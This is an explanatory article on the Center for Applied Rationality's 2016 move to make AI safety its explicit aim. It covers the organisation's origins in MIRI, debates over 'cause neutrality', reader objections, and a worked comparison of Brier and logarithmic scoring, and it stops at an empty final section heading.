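# The Center for Applied Rationality's 2016 decision to refocus on AI safety

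## CFAR, MIRI and the idea of a cause-neutral school of rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit organisation that teaches techniques for thinking more clearly, mostly in short residential workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in Berkeley, California, in 2012. In December 2016 CFAR announced that its aim was now explicitly AI safety, meaning work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. The announcement divided its supporters. Some supporters and two of the four founders had wanted a school that took no position on which of the world's problems its students should work on. But CFAR had grown out of an institute for AI research, and Salamon had AI in mind from the beginning.

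### What CFAR taught, and to how many

CFAR's staff used "rationality" for two abilities. Epistemic rationality is the ability to form accurate beliefs, especially when evidence is thin or a person wants one answer to be true. Instrumental rationality is skill in reaching one's goals, whatever they are.

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, took people from any field. Salamon (2025), in *What's going on at CFAR?*, describes a format unchanged since about 2015, in which about 25 guests and a dozen staff and volunteers go on retreat for four and a half days. The guests take small classes, often working in pairs, and then try the techniques on real problems in their own lives. An early favourite was a class on the "value of information", which one of the organisers described in the comments under Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). Students learned to estimate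 what a piece of information would be worth before spending time or money to get it. For example, someone who wonders whether another route to work is quicker would weigh the bother of one trial run against the minutes saved on every later trip.

CFAR was small. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, by Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, lists seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015. At 25 participants each, that comes to about 500 people in three years. At the end of 2013, according to its fundraising appeal *Why CFAR?* (2013), it had five full-time salaried employees and two hourly workers who were roughly full-time. It also ran the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a camp for mathematically gifted high-school students, and in July 2015 a three-week fellows' programme for MIRI, the AI institute it had come from.

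CFAR (2025) reports an average score of 9.2 out of 10 for the question "Are you glad you came?" at its workshops before 2020, but a rise in participants' life satisfaction of only 0.17 standard deviations after a year. In the exit survey from the first camp, in 2011, the median participant gave 10 out of 10 for being glad to have come, but 7 for whether their epistemic rationality had improved. Participants were judging themselves at the end of an intense week in good company, so even the 7 is weak evidence that they reasoned better afterwards.

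### MIRI and the communities around it

The institute behind CFAR was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), its president, Michael Vassar, observed that machines keep overtaking people at one task after another. He argued that once they overtake people at designing AI, they can improve themselves, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Vassar called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to bring enormous gains in human well-being if the resulting machines had stable and beneficial goals. MIRI researched how to ensure that they would.

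People at MIRI considered a failure here an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. A large nuclear war or an engineered plague might be another. Few people worked on existential risk from AI at the time. In 2011 the institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Salamon, who joined the field in 2008, remembers perhaps twenty people doing the equivalent of about five full-time jobs.

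Much of MIRI's support came from the rationality community, a loose group of people who gathered around the web forum LessWrong. MIRI ran the forum, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning for it, known as the Sequences. By 2011 the forum had over 100,000 visitors a month, and readers were holding meetups in London, New York and more than twenty other places. CFAR later drew most of its staff and many of its students from these readers. Applicants to its early camps who had read fifteen or twenty of Yudkowsky's essays could expect to follow the classes.

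Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement from the rationality movement, though many people belong to both. Its members try to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. An effective altruist with a thousand dollars to give would compare what the money could do in several fields, such as global health and animal welfare, before choosing a charity. By the end of 2013, CFAR had made closer connections with effective altruists one of its main goals for 2014.

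### From minicamp to separate charity

According to Jennifer Kahn's 2016 New York Times article on CFAR, which Rice and Naik quote, CFAR grew out of MIRI's difficulty in getting people to take AI risk seriously. Over the years Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about the subject and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon, who had been at MIRI for three years, volunteered to work out how to get past this. This diagnosis implied that people who lacked the habits needed to weigh arguments about AI had to practice reasoning before further arguments would help them much.

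The first trial ran in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011. Salamon announced it on LessWrong as a *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011). She planned sixteen three-hour sessions: eight on rationality, five on social skills such as body language and dress, and three on existential risk. About 112 people applied for just over 20 places. MIRI paid for the participants' lodging, meals and tuition because, Salamon wrote in the announcement, reducing existential risk would take more "rational, effective people" who could do the research, pay for it, or use their influence in other ways. A longer Rationality Boot Camp, with room for ten, followed that summer.

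MIRI was already planning to hand this work to a new charity. Rice and Naik date the charity's articles of incorporation, under the name Feynman Foundation, to 18 July 2011, while the Boot Camp was still going on. MIRI's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 says that MIRI wanted to spin off rationality training so that its own staff could concentrate on research. MIRI was still interested in what the training might bring it. The plan treats the rationality community as a critical source of money and talent, and calls for more critical thinkers in the wider world "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising".

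MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) shows the same double purpose, presenting the SPARC camp both as part of the spin-off and as a way to find young mathematicians for MIRI's research.

The training was meanwhile moving away from AI. For the three minicamps of 2012, Salamon dropped "Existential Risk" from the title and removed the three sessions on it from the timetable. Guests could still ask about the subject in one-to-one meetings, "optionally for those interested". They now paid $650 for three days or $1,500 for eight. The instructors included all four of CFAR's founders, as well as Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. Before CFAR had become independent, one reader who liked the camps asked for a breakdown of the costs, to reassure outsiders that this was not a fundraiser for MIRI. An organiser answered with the price of board and lodging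 and the instructors' modest pay.

CFAR became independent in the second half of 2012. It took its present name in July, the same month that MIRI (2012) told its newsletter subscribers that CFAR should be able to spin off by the end of the year. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser called it "now-separate", although the two organisations continued to share some staff and office space. He also wrote that CFAR was now developing his institute's "interests in rationality training", which does not fit well with the idea that CFAR had no stake in any cause.

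According to *Center for Applied Rationality*, an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, Galef was president until 2016. Salamon was executive director. In 2025, Salamon wrote that she had taken up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people working on AI risk a community where they would feel less alienated from their surroundings. This recollection differs from the reason she gave in 2011, which was about producing capable people, but both reasons relate to AI risk.

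In *CFAR – Second Impression and a Bleg* (2013), Ben Hoffman compared a later workshop with the minicamp he had attended in 2011 and found the teaching far more specific and practical. But he was disappointed that CFAR seemed to have neglected or postponed much of epistemic rationality in favour of personal effectiveness. He thought the neglected part, though harder to teach, could matter a great deal for saving the world. CFAR's staff seem to have agreed, since their goals for 2014 included more classes on epistemic rationality. A participant in those years could easily have spent four days on habits, plans and motivation and left thinking that CFAR had no particular interest in AI.

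### Two meanings of "cause neutrality"

Effective altruists call a field in which one can do good a "cause", and "cause neutrality" is their term. It has never had one fixed meaning. Stefan Schubert, in *Understanding cause-neutrality* (2017), a working paper from the Centre for Effective Altruism, found people using it for four separate concepts:

- Cause-impartiality means choosing a cause by an impartial estimate of how much good one can do there.
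- Cause-agnosticism means being uncertain how the causes compare.
- A cause-general investment builds a capacity that can serve any cause. Money is one example and good reasoning is another.
- Cause-divergent investments go to several particular causes at once.

Schubert mainly argues that cause-impartiality does not entail any of the other three. A person can choose a cause impartially, become certain of that choice, and put everything into it.

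People who called CFAR cause-neutral sometimes meant that its staff were cause-impartial, which is to say that they would follow the evidence and had no prior loyalty to any cause. At other times they meant that CFAR as an organisation held no view on causes and left the choice to its students. This second meaning doesn't quite match anything on Schubert's list, though it is closest to a cause-general investment, since a school of reasoning builds a skill that a malaria researcher and an AI researcher can both use. But it is a rule about what an organisation will take sides on, which the organisation can follow even if all its staff privately hold firm opinions.

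A group can choose its cause impartially and still not be neutral between causes. In an invented example, ten friends with no initial favourite pool their savings and spend a year comparing malaria, the treatment of farm animals and the danger of nuclear war. They conclude that bed nets against malaria do the most good per dollar, name themselves the Malaria Fund, and give to nothing else. Their choice was impartial, and they would move the money if nets stopped working. Even so, a student who asked them whether she should make a career in preventing nuclear war could expect them to steer her towards malaria. She might still trust their calculations, but she would be unwise to treat them as a neutral careers service.

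Before 2016, Salamon, like the ten friends, could say in good faith that she had weighed the alternatives and settled on AI risk. CFAR's public statements left open whether the school she directed should have a view of its own. *Why CFAR?* expressed the staff's hope of eventually producing graduates with both the ability and the will to deal with serious problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". It also promised to seed CFAR's community with diverse perspectives on how to do good. A donor who wanted a school without a view could read this as a promise to leave the choice of problem to the students, while one who cared only about impartiality could read it as a promise to follow the evidence, even if it led to a single problem.

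CFAR's grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that began funding it in 2016, comes closer to taking a view on which problems matter. CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones* describes the organization's mission as "pointing competent people at important problems" and making those people more skilled. Pointing people at important problems requires someone at CFAR to decide which problems are important, or at least which ones to show them.

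Inside CFAR, the ambiguity was there from the start. Two of its four founders, Smith and Galef, joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation, while the colleague who directed it had come to the work because of AI. Salamon acknowledged this difference in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). She wrote that she had "goofed this up", with those two most of all, and blamed poor planning rather than any scheme. Her account of the motive deserves some caution because she was judging her own conduct, but she had no reason to invent the difference itself, since it reflected badly on her.

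## What CFAR announced in December 2016 and what it said would change

CFAR published three documents about its purpose in the first half of December 2016. Salamon posted the first on LessWrong on 3 December. CFAR then put a mission statement on its redesigned website, and readers were discussing it by 10 December. Salamon's second LessWrong post, on cause neutrality, is dated 12 December, although she was already asking a reader about "our two new docs" on the 10th. By the end of the month, CFAR had a new president and a new executive director.

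### The post of 3 December

Salamon (2016) began *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* by reporting that the staff had spent some months trying to agree on a simple mission and build an organisation that worked. She compared this with the Singularity Institute's recovery under Luke Muehlhauser, when, she said, a simple and intelligible structure replaced chaos. She wrote that CFAR now had to become intelligible to outsiders too, and promised several posts to help with this.

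In describing the mission, she wrote that CFAR cared a great deal about AI safety and, more broadly, about raising the odds that humanity "reaches the stars". CFAR believed that poor collective thinking held this work back more than any shortage of people who endorsed AI safety. It would therefore look for ways to improve how people think, both alone and together, "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". Focusing on this group was the largest commitment in the post, because CFAR's standard course took people from any field.

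Salamon named three groups that CFAR had found and meant to serve:

- graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem and wanted to think better;
- students and others connected with effective altruism who wanted careers that would do the most good;
- "rationality geeks" who would work seriously on how good thinking happens, even in a field as confusing as AI safety.

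She suspected that these people could add the most to humanity's odds of survival for each dollar CFAR spent, and conceded that this partly reflected CFAR's own strengths. She also wrote that CFAR had "been focusing on them" already, so the list partly described current practice.

It was less clear whether CFAR's cause was AI safety or existential risk in general, because Salamon used both terms. She wrote that CFAR's working model roughly followed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence, and that general AI would be an enormous event if anyone invented it. When a reader asked why CFAR had picked AI over nuclear war or totalitarian government, she said a post on the subject was coming.

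CFAR planned to spread general thinking skills among these groups rather than its own opinions, and hoped the skills would pass from one researcher to the next. Its reason was that making AI safe was still a research problem and nobody yet had opinions worth copying. Salamon called this "Brier boosting", in contrast to "signal boosting", which means getting more people to repeat a message. The name refers to the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while one who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

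The name was a poor choice. Jonah Sinick pointed out in the comments that a lower Brier score is better, so boosting one would be bad. He added that the score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave 1% to something that then happened from one who gave it one in a million, a drawback for people who worry about unlikely catastrophes. Salamon answered that she had only meant a pun. Her point was that improving people's accuracy is better than promoting almost any particular view.

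In a footnote, Salamon explained that "we believe X" meant that CFAR as an organisation planned and acted as though X were true, not that every member of staff believed it. She compared this to CFAR promising someone a T-shirt, which the organisation would owe but its individual employees would not. She wanted staff to be free to follow the evidence to any conclusion, while outsiders could still predict what CFAR would do. An instructor could thus doubt that AI was especially dangerous and keep the job, but would be working to a plan that assumed it was.

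### What would continue, and a sentence that Salamon deleted

After talking to guests at CFAR's open house, Salamon added a clarification to the post. She wrote that although CFAR's "aim is explicitly AI Safety," it still needed an art of rationality and a community of people who cared about it, and would invest at least something in both. If funds allowed, CFAR would also run exploratory workshops to fill gaps in the art, and it would not plan all of them by working backwards from AI safety.

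Planning backwards, or "backchaining", means starting from the goal, asking what would have to happen just before it, and repeating the question until reaching a step that can be taken now. If the goal is that advanced AI causes no catastrophe, a planner might ask whose decisions will matter, then what errors those people are likely to make, and then what a four-day course could do about them. CFAR had already run events for narrow audiences of this kind, including "CFAR for ML Researchers" and the "Workshop on AI Safety Strategy", and a reader of the mission statement asked about the results of those two.

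Salamon said CFAR would also keep its open workshops, "at least for now", in reply to a reader who hoped somebody else would take over if it dropped its courses for the general educated public. CFAR would focus less directly on the open workshops and more on targeted programmes, but she expected staff to spend about as much time developing the workshops as before. Her reasons for keeping them were that an independent rationality community, with varied people doing varied things, improved the art of rationality and kept it honest, and that CFAR still depended on workshop fees for part of its operating budget.

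The second reason would no longer apply if CFAR found the money elsewhere, so its assurance about the open courses was only conditional. CFAR kept its word for at least the first year. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists eight main workshops for 2017, compared with four in 2015, although two of the eight were "Tier II" events.

On 10 December Salamon agreed that the framing mattered and replaced the clarification with links to the two new documents. A commenter under *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* had said that her claims in the post were more reasonable than the impression it gave. The commenter pointed out that she had never actually written there that AI safety was a new focus, but the title looked very much like "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety", and the clarification then called AI safety the explicit aim. Another reader admitted to having misread the title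 that way until the comment appeared.

So the plainest statement of the new aim was on the page for about a week. Salamon still stood by it in the second post, where she referred to "our new focus on AI safety" and took AI safety as CFAR's aim in her reasoning. But someone who came to the first post after 10 December and did not follow the links would have found a softer announcement than the one CFAR's supporters had been arguing about.

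### The mission statement on the website

The website document committed CFAR to giving high-quality training to a small number of people it thought were "in an unusually good position to help the world". One reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* asked for evidence that CFAR's students were in such a position, compared with equally intelligent people elsewhere in rich countries. CFAR still had to judge who fit that description, as in its grant proposal, but it now told the public which problems it had in mind.

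Salamon also argued that such people would need training in how to think because AI safety had no established body of answers. In physics or in running a laundromat, she wrote, a person can get right answers by deferring to those who already know. One reader objected that parts of modern physics showed nearly the opposite, and cited critics of the field. Salamon granted the point and said she had meant the physics of everyday objects, such as how long a dropped penny takes to reach the ground.

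Another passage discussed how hard to pursue an uncertain direction. According to a hostile commenter, CFAR compared this to a driver who is unsure of the road but has decided to go a certain distance before turning round. Driving slowly would only delay finding out whether the road was right. The commenter accepted this for cars but not for CFAR, because an organisation, unlike a driver, can try several roads at once. The objection has some force, since staff can divide their weeks between projects. But it holds only if an organisation as small as CFAR could pursue several aims without doing all of them badly, which Salamon denied in her second post.

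Most of the complaints were about the language. A reader in the thread under *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* listed examples from the document's first few paragraphs, including "original seeing", "thinker/doer", "know the right passwords" and "double crux", and warned that they would put off some of the people CFAR wanted to attract. "Existential risk" and "AI safety" appeared in the second bullet point without definitions. Salamon promised to add links, though the first reader had already remarked that links to explanations still leave newcomers with a lot of work. Others could not find a mission statement in the document, and one thought it read more like "Anna's thoughts on CFAR's identity".

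Most of these complaints came from people who knew the vocabulary. One of them suspected that they could follow certain passages only because they had talked with Salamon before. Salamon had said at the start of the month that CFAR needed to become intelligible to outsiders, and by that measure the statement failed.

### What CFAR would keep of cause neutrality

Salamon wrote the second post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, because people had come to her with concerns. Several thought AI safety was extremely important and wanted CFAR to stay neutral for that reason, since an open focus on AI might scare off useful participants. She divided "cause neutrality" into parts and asked which of the parts people valued CFAR could still provide.

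She made three promises about how CFAR would treat students. The first was that it would try to include everything students would want to know from their own point of view, even if its staff considered some of it misleading or irrelevant, or thought it might lead to the wrong conclusion. When one reader did not understand this, another gave an example. Alice believes in high taxes and a strong welfare state, and Bob, a libertarian, asks her what she knows about a policy question. Alice could give him only the evidence for her side, everything relevant that she knows, or everything that a person with Bob's assumptions would find credible. On this reader's interpretation, CFAR was ruling out the first option and aiming for one of the others. A reply on CFAR's behalf confirmed this, with the reservation that CFAR "will seriously attempt this, at least".

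Salamon also promised to introduce students to skilled thinkers they would want to meet, whatever those thinkers believed, and to let students develop their own values and arguments towards either side of a question.

Her last and most general promise was that CFAR would try to cooperate with each student's "extrapolated volition", a term from Yudkowsky's writing for what a person would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. As a practical test, she said CFAR should do nothing that would work less well if people knew the method behind it. For example, a policy of seating undecided students next to a persuasive AI researcher at dinner would fail the test if knowing the reason would put the students on their guard. A class on estimating probabilities would pass, because it works just as well when the students know what the teacher is doing.

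Salamon also said that CFAR would not hide its viewpoint. A reader who was undecided about the new focus agreed, and thought it plainly wrong for staff to pretend to have no views or for an organisation to conceal its own. The reader still wanted CFAR to take as few official positions as possible.

CFAR also would not emphasize every use of rationality equally or try to reach all kinds of people evenly. Salamon wrote that it was too small to do so without suffering "horrible dilution" and missing its best opportunities. This reason concerns staff time, and does not imply, as one surprised commenter thought, that an AI researcher needs a different kind of reasoning from a doctor.

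Salamon explained in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* that CFAR had to look for recruits who could train with it and who would be better at helping AI safety if they reasoned more skillfully. When a reader asked about managers and policy people who would never do research at a place like MIRI, the answer was that CFAR would "love to help those people train". Recruitment therefore extended beyond technical researchers, but its purpose was still to help AI safety.

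The promises covered how CFAR would treat students at its workshops, while the refusals affected who would attend. A student who leaned towards a career in preventing nuclear war could expect a fair hearing and an honest account of the arguments. But CFAR would not seek out such students as actively, and they would know before applying which cause it favoured. Outsiders could see from CFAR's programme of events which students it was trying to attract, but they had to rely on the staff's good faith or on reports from attendees for how it treated them.

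### A new president, and a project without opinions on AI

Galef, who had wanted a cause-neutral organisation, stepped down as president at the end of 2016. According to Rice and Naik, Salamon moved from executive director to president, and Pete Michaud, who had written CFAR's fundraising appeal the year before, replaced her as executive director. Smith, who had also wanted CFAR to be cause-neutral, was still an instructor there in January 2018. Michaud was executive director until February 2018, when he wrote in CFAR's *Fundraising and leadership updates* that Salamon would remain president and chair of the board.

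On 10 December Salamon told a reader that Galef would be launching a small spin-off called Convergence, "under the auspices of CFAR for now", which would take no position on AI. It would arrange "double crux" conversations between effective altruists and people close to the movement in technology and academia. In a double crux, two people who disagree look for a question on which both their opinions depend. For example, two managers who disagree about moving the office might find that both their opinions depend on whether the move would lengthen most employees' commutes, which they can then check. Four days later CFAR's website listed Galef under the "Convergence project".

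In *I'm overdue for a career update!*, Galef (2017) publicly announced her departure on 28 February and described two plans: a book on "scout mindset", her name for thinking that aims at accuracy, and the Update Project. The Update Project was Convergence under a new name, as she later confirmed to Naik, though its focus had shifted a little. The timing suggests that she may have left because of the new mission, but she may simply have preferred the new work.

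In *The Update Project*, Galef said she brought together small groups of people from technology, academia, charities and government who disagreed on some topic. She aimed to help decision-makers form more accurate views, especially about how to have a large positive effect on the world. She called the project "pretty much ideologically neutral" and, though she had opinions, did not promote them while running it. This was almost the reverse of the arrangement in Salamon's footnote, where CFAR had a view that its employees did not have to share. Open Philanthropy, which was also funding CFAR, paid for Galef's time and expenses under a contract.

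The Update Project could not replace a cause-neutral CFAR because it offered conversations to a few selected people and no courses to the public. Salamon had first mentioned Convergence to a reader who was glad to hear of it but thought it was too specialised to settle most of the worries about CFAR's new focus.

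## The case for naming AI safety as the aim

Salamon never set out the case for the new aim as a formal argument, but her posts and her replies to readers contain one. In steps, it runs:

1. If anyone ever builds general AI, it will matter enormously for humanity's future.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe, so safety is a research problem.
3. Poor thinking, by individuals and by groups, holds that research back more than any shortage of people who endorse the cause.
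4. A small organisation that teaches thinking does the most good by training the few people best placed to help.
5. CFAR should therefore choose its students with AI safety in mind, and say so.

The argument depends most on the claim about poor thinking. If the field mainly lacked money, or people willing to work in it, CFAR could accept that AI safety was vital and unsolved and still conclude that it should raise funds or recruit, neither of which requires a school of rationality.

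### An enormous problem that nobody had solved

Salamon's claim about the importance of AI was conditional, and her supporters' arguments did not depend on AI being the most likely danger. A commenter under *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*, a LessWrong thread about a blogger's criticism of the decision, pointed out that people can devote their careers to AI safety while giving it only a 10% chance of mattering. Another commenter thought the stakes were so large that CFAR could defend the choice even if AI was probably not the world's biggest problem.

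Both commenters were reasoning about expected value, which multiplies the size of a benefit by the chance of getting it. With invented figures, a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good is worth 100 units, while a 90% chance of doing 50 is worth only 45. The method is sound, but the result depends on the figures, and neither commenter gave any. Engineered plagues and nuclear war also combine huge stakes with uncertain odds, so the argument from stakes puts AI on a short list of candidates but doesn't show that it should come first.

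Readers objected less to the claim that AI safety was unsolved. One commenter in the same thread, who reconstructed Salamon's reasoning from conversations with her, wrote that nobody knew what design an advanced AI would have, how to make it safe, or how to deal with the companies and governments involved. Salamon joked that CFAR had investigated and, like the satirical newspaper The Onion, found no supremely competent group taking care of the problem behind the scenes.

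### Whether poor thinking was the bottleneck

In *Why CFAR's Mission?*, published eleven months before the announcement, Salamon (2016) gave a reason to think that good reasoners were scarce. People who reasoned extremely well, and were also competent and caring, would already have found a way to make a difference to the world's largest problems. A commenter, Zoltan Berrigomo, answered that having a large effect on the world also takes luck and a talent for persuading people who are not thinking rationally. Another reader replied that if luck matters, the world needs more good reasoners, so that some of them get lucky. That reply supports CFAR's training, but it also makes the number of people trained important again.

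Other readers asked whether the people who mattered most needed the training. Under *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, one reader doubted that anyone who knew a lot about AI could be badly lacking in rationality. A supporter replied that expertise in AI mostly requires raw intelligence and a certain kind of curiosity, and that many very intelligent people rarely examine their own thinking. The supporter had learned a lot of mathematics that way, through ability and demanding teachers.

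Someone else in the thread told a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Kahneman was writing a school textbook on judgement with a team of experts, who guessed they needed about two more years. He asked one of them how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team carried on anyway and took eight years.

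The story is good evidence that experts can fail to apply what they know. Another reader noticed that it also raises a problem for CFAR, because if studying the fallacy did not protect Kahneman, a workshop might not protect anyone. Someone replied that training may make people less prone to an error without making them immune. That is reasonable, but the case for CFAR then depends on how much training helps, and nobody in the thread had a figure.

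A supporter also suggested that AI researchers might dismiss the danger because admitting it would mean their own work was dangerous. A sceptic replied that safety researchers have the opposite motive, since without the danger they would be nobodies working on a problem that doesn't exist. This reply partly supports Salamon's case. If both groups are tempted to believe what suits them, poor thinking is an obstacle, and the people already working on AI safety need the training as much as anyone.

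The same sceptic objected, more damagingly, that specialist knowledge matters far more than intelligence or general thinking skills. If AI safety needed philosophy, the sceptic argued, AI experts should work with philosophers of ethics and of mind, much as doctors do on medical ethics. Neither the sceptic nor CFAR's supporters, who held that general skills carry over into a technical field, cited any studies to support their view.

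Salamon also made two comparisons at once when she wrote that collective thinking was a tighter limit than the number of people who "verbally endorse or act on" AI safety. More endorsements probably would not have helped much, because people who only endorse AI safety do no research on it. But few people were doing that research. When CFAR compiled case studies of its alumni's effect on existential risk, it described MIRI as one of the main organisations doing technical research on AI safety, with six research fellows. In a field that small, a few more able researchers could have mattered as much as better reasoning among the existing ones.

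One success that supporters cited better fits the rival explanation, that AI safety was short of endorsement and funding. They credited CFAR's alumni and volunteers with helping the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, hold the conference after which Elon Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. If they are right, CFAR helped the field by bringing in an influential supporter and his money.

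There was little direct evidence that the training improved research. When Alyssa Vance asked for examples of real problems that CFAR's students had solved by thinking better, Salamon listed small ones, such as estimating the minutes a person will spend commuting in a year. For larger problems there was "not much to point to as yet", though some alumni were running start-ups or doing research at MIRI. Another reader, who had taken CFAR's training, said that almost everything useful in it was about getting things done and very little was about forming accurate beliefs.

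Salamon had worked on AI risk for eight years by then, and her opinion that muddled thinking was slowing the field deserves some weight. But nobody in the public discussion measured that problem against the shortage of researchers or money, so the central premise remained an informed guess.

### Spreading accuracy instead of opinions

If poor thinking was the obstacle, CFAR had to avoid adding to it by promoting its own conclusions. Salamon therefore preferred "Brier boosting", or teaching accuracy, to "signal boosting". She admitted that CFAR's staff felt the usual temptation to get everyone else to replace their own theories of AI safety with CFAR's.

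Suppose a workshop persuades 25 guests to accept its teachers' estimate of when general AI will arrive. If the estimate is wrong by thirty years, all 25 share the error, and their agreement makes the estimate look better supported than it is. If the workshop instead teaches the guests to make and check their own estimates, their errors will differ and some guests may correct the teachers.

Jonah Sinick's objection to the name, that the Brier score treats small probabilities badly, is easiest to see in numbers. For an event that happens, a forecaster who gave it probability *p* receives a Brier penalty of (1 − *p*)². Sinick preferred the logarithmic score, whose penalty can be written as −ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Four forecasters who gave the event different probabilities would score as follows:

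| Probability given | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 4.61 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 13.82 |

When an event happens, the Brier penalties for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 differ by 0.11, even though the forecasts are nearly the same. A forecast of one in a million is ten thousand times smaller than a forecast of 1%, but their penalties differ by only 0.02. Under the logarithmic score, the first gap is 0.22 and the second is 9.21, which matches most people's sense of who made the worse mistake.

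Sinick also showed that rephrasing a prediction can change its Brier score. Suppose a basketball player takes three free throws and makes them all. A forecaster who gave each throw a 90% chance and is scored on each one receives 3 × (0.1)² = 0.03. A forecaster who uses the same odds but predicts all three successes as a single event gives it a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 and receives (0.271)² ≈ 0.073. The logarithmic penalty is about 0.32 either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

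All this concerns how to measure accuracy, and would have mattered if CFAR had used Brier scores to rank forecasters of rare catastrophes. It does not affect the choice between teaching accuracy and promoting opinions, because under both Brier and logarithmic scoring, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. A commenter called Academian, who preferred logarithmic scoring and had used it in a forecasting game, disliked the name but supported the new focus "whole-heartedly". Sarah Constantin thought that helping people find the truth for themselves already had a name, the Socratic method.

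Brier boosting had two larger difficulties. First, nobody can score a forecast about an AI catastrophe until it is too late to learn from the result, so CFAR would have had to train people on questions with quicker answers and hope the skill carried over. Second, CFAR would still not be neutral about AI. The policy kept CFAR's theories about how to make AI safe out of the classroom, but CFAR would still choose many students because they already cared about the problem.

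### Training a few well-placed people

In the comments under *Why CFAR's Mission?*, Salamon had explained how CFAR weighed potential students. It looked for a high product of two quantities: how much a person was likely to help the world if they thought well, and how easily CFAR could teach them. To use invented scores, a government minister with 8 for influence and 1 for ease of teaching would have a product of 8, while a graduate student in machine learning with 4 for influence and 5 for ease would have 20 and be the better choice. Salamon said that students strong in science and mathematics tended to do well on both counts, and that politicians were harder for CFAR to reach and teach. CFAR still wanted aspiring politicians and civil servants to come, and had found financial aid for several.

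CFAR's teaching method gave it another reason to be selective. Salamon said it had tried classes of one to three hours, day-long events and workshops of various lengths. Participants in the residential workshops rated themselves as more glad they had come, and seemed to the staff to absorb the way of thinking more deeply. If that impression was right, CFAR could not easily reach many more people by switching to evening classes, and workshop places were scarce.

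In the 3 December post, Salamon asked readers whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who had them. She meant to show that training other people can be in one's own interest. A student who learns to plan a career better gets most of the benefit, but everyone benefits if the designer of a dangerous technology learns to notice a mistake in time.

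The argument assumes that CFAR could tell in advance who would matter. Its evidence was mostly the case studies, which compared what alumni had done with guesses at what they would have done without CFAR. Such guesses are hard to avoid, since nobody can observe what would have happened, but CFAR stood to gain from favorable ones. When a donor asked whether to give to CFAR instead of MIRI, Salamon was fairly modest. She thought both were very good buys that year and expected the case for MIRI to be "somewhat more straight-forward". MIRI researched AI safety directly, while a gift to CFAR helped only if the training worked and the right people received it.

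One supporter argued that the narrower focus would also improve CFAR's teaching. The commenter thought CFAR had struggled to build classes on forming accurate beliefs because most people seldom need to weigh thin and conflicting evidence. People working on AI safety need to do so constantly, so CFAR could develop the techniques by working on their problems. The commenter labelled this as speculation, but it would explain why Hoffman had found so little material on forming accurate beliefs at the 2013 workshop. On this argument, specialising would also advance the general art of rationality, which an opponent of the new aim could value too.

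### The argument from honesty

CFAR could have chosen its students with AI safety in mind without saying so. Some supporters thought a public aim would help people committed to AI safety to coordinate, but the better reason for announcing it was honesty. Salamon's concern about AI affected which students CFAR sought and which programmes it ran. Students deserved to know this before taking career advice from its staff, as did donors, who were paying for the work.

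The commenter who had reconstructed Salamon's reasoning also argued, separately from the case for specialising, that to the extent AI safety was already CFAR's goal, it was better to be honest about it. Under *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, one reader felt "a lot of relief" that CFAR was being open about its overall goals, and another intended to keep donating. A reader who did not think AI safety was important disliked the goals but was happy that CFAR was explicit about them.

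One opponent's response shows why donors needed to know CFAR's aim. This donor had held back from giving more in earlier years, partly because they suspected CFAR was biased in the causes it promoted. After the announcement, they stopped giving altogether. CFAR lost the money, but the donor could now decide knowing what CFAR was trying to do.

Salamon expected CFAR to find honesty easier under the new mission. She compared most failures of integrity to telling a friend that a project will be finished by Tuesday and then not finishing it, and thought a simpler, clearer aim would help CFAR keep its word. The comparison is a little generous to CFAR, because the friend would soon find out that the project was late, while a student at a school described as cause-neutral might never learn that its director had a cause.

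Honesty required CFAR to disclose its priorities, but this did not show that the priorities were right. Salamon could have met the requirement by stating her own view of AI without the organisation adopting one. To justify making AI safety the official aim, her supporters still needed the premises about poor thinking and well-placed students.

### "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk"

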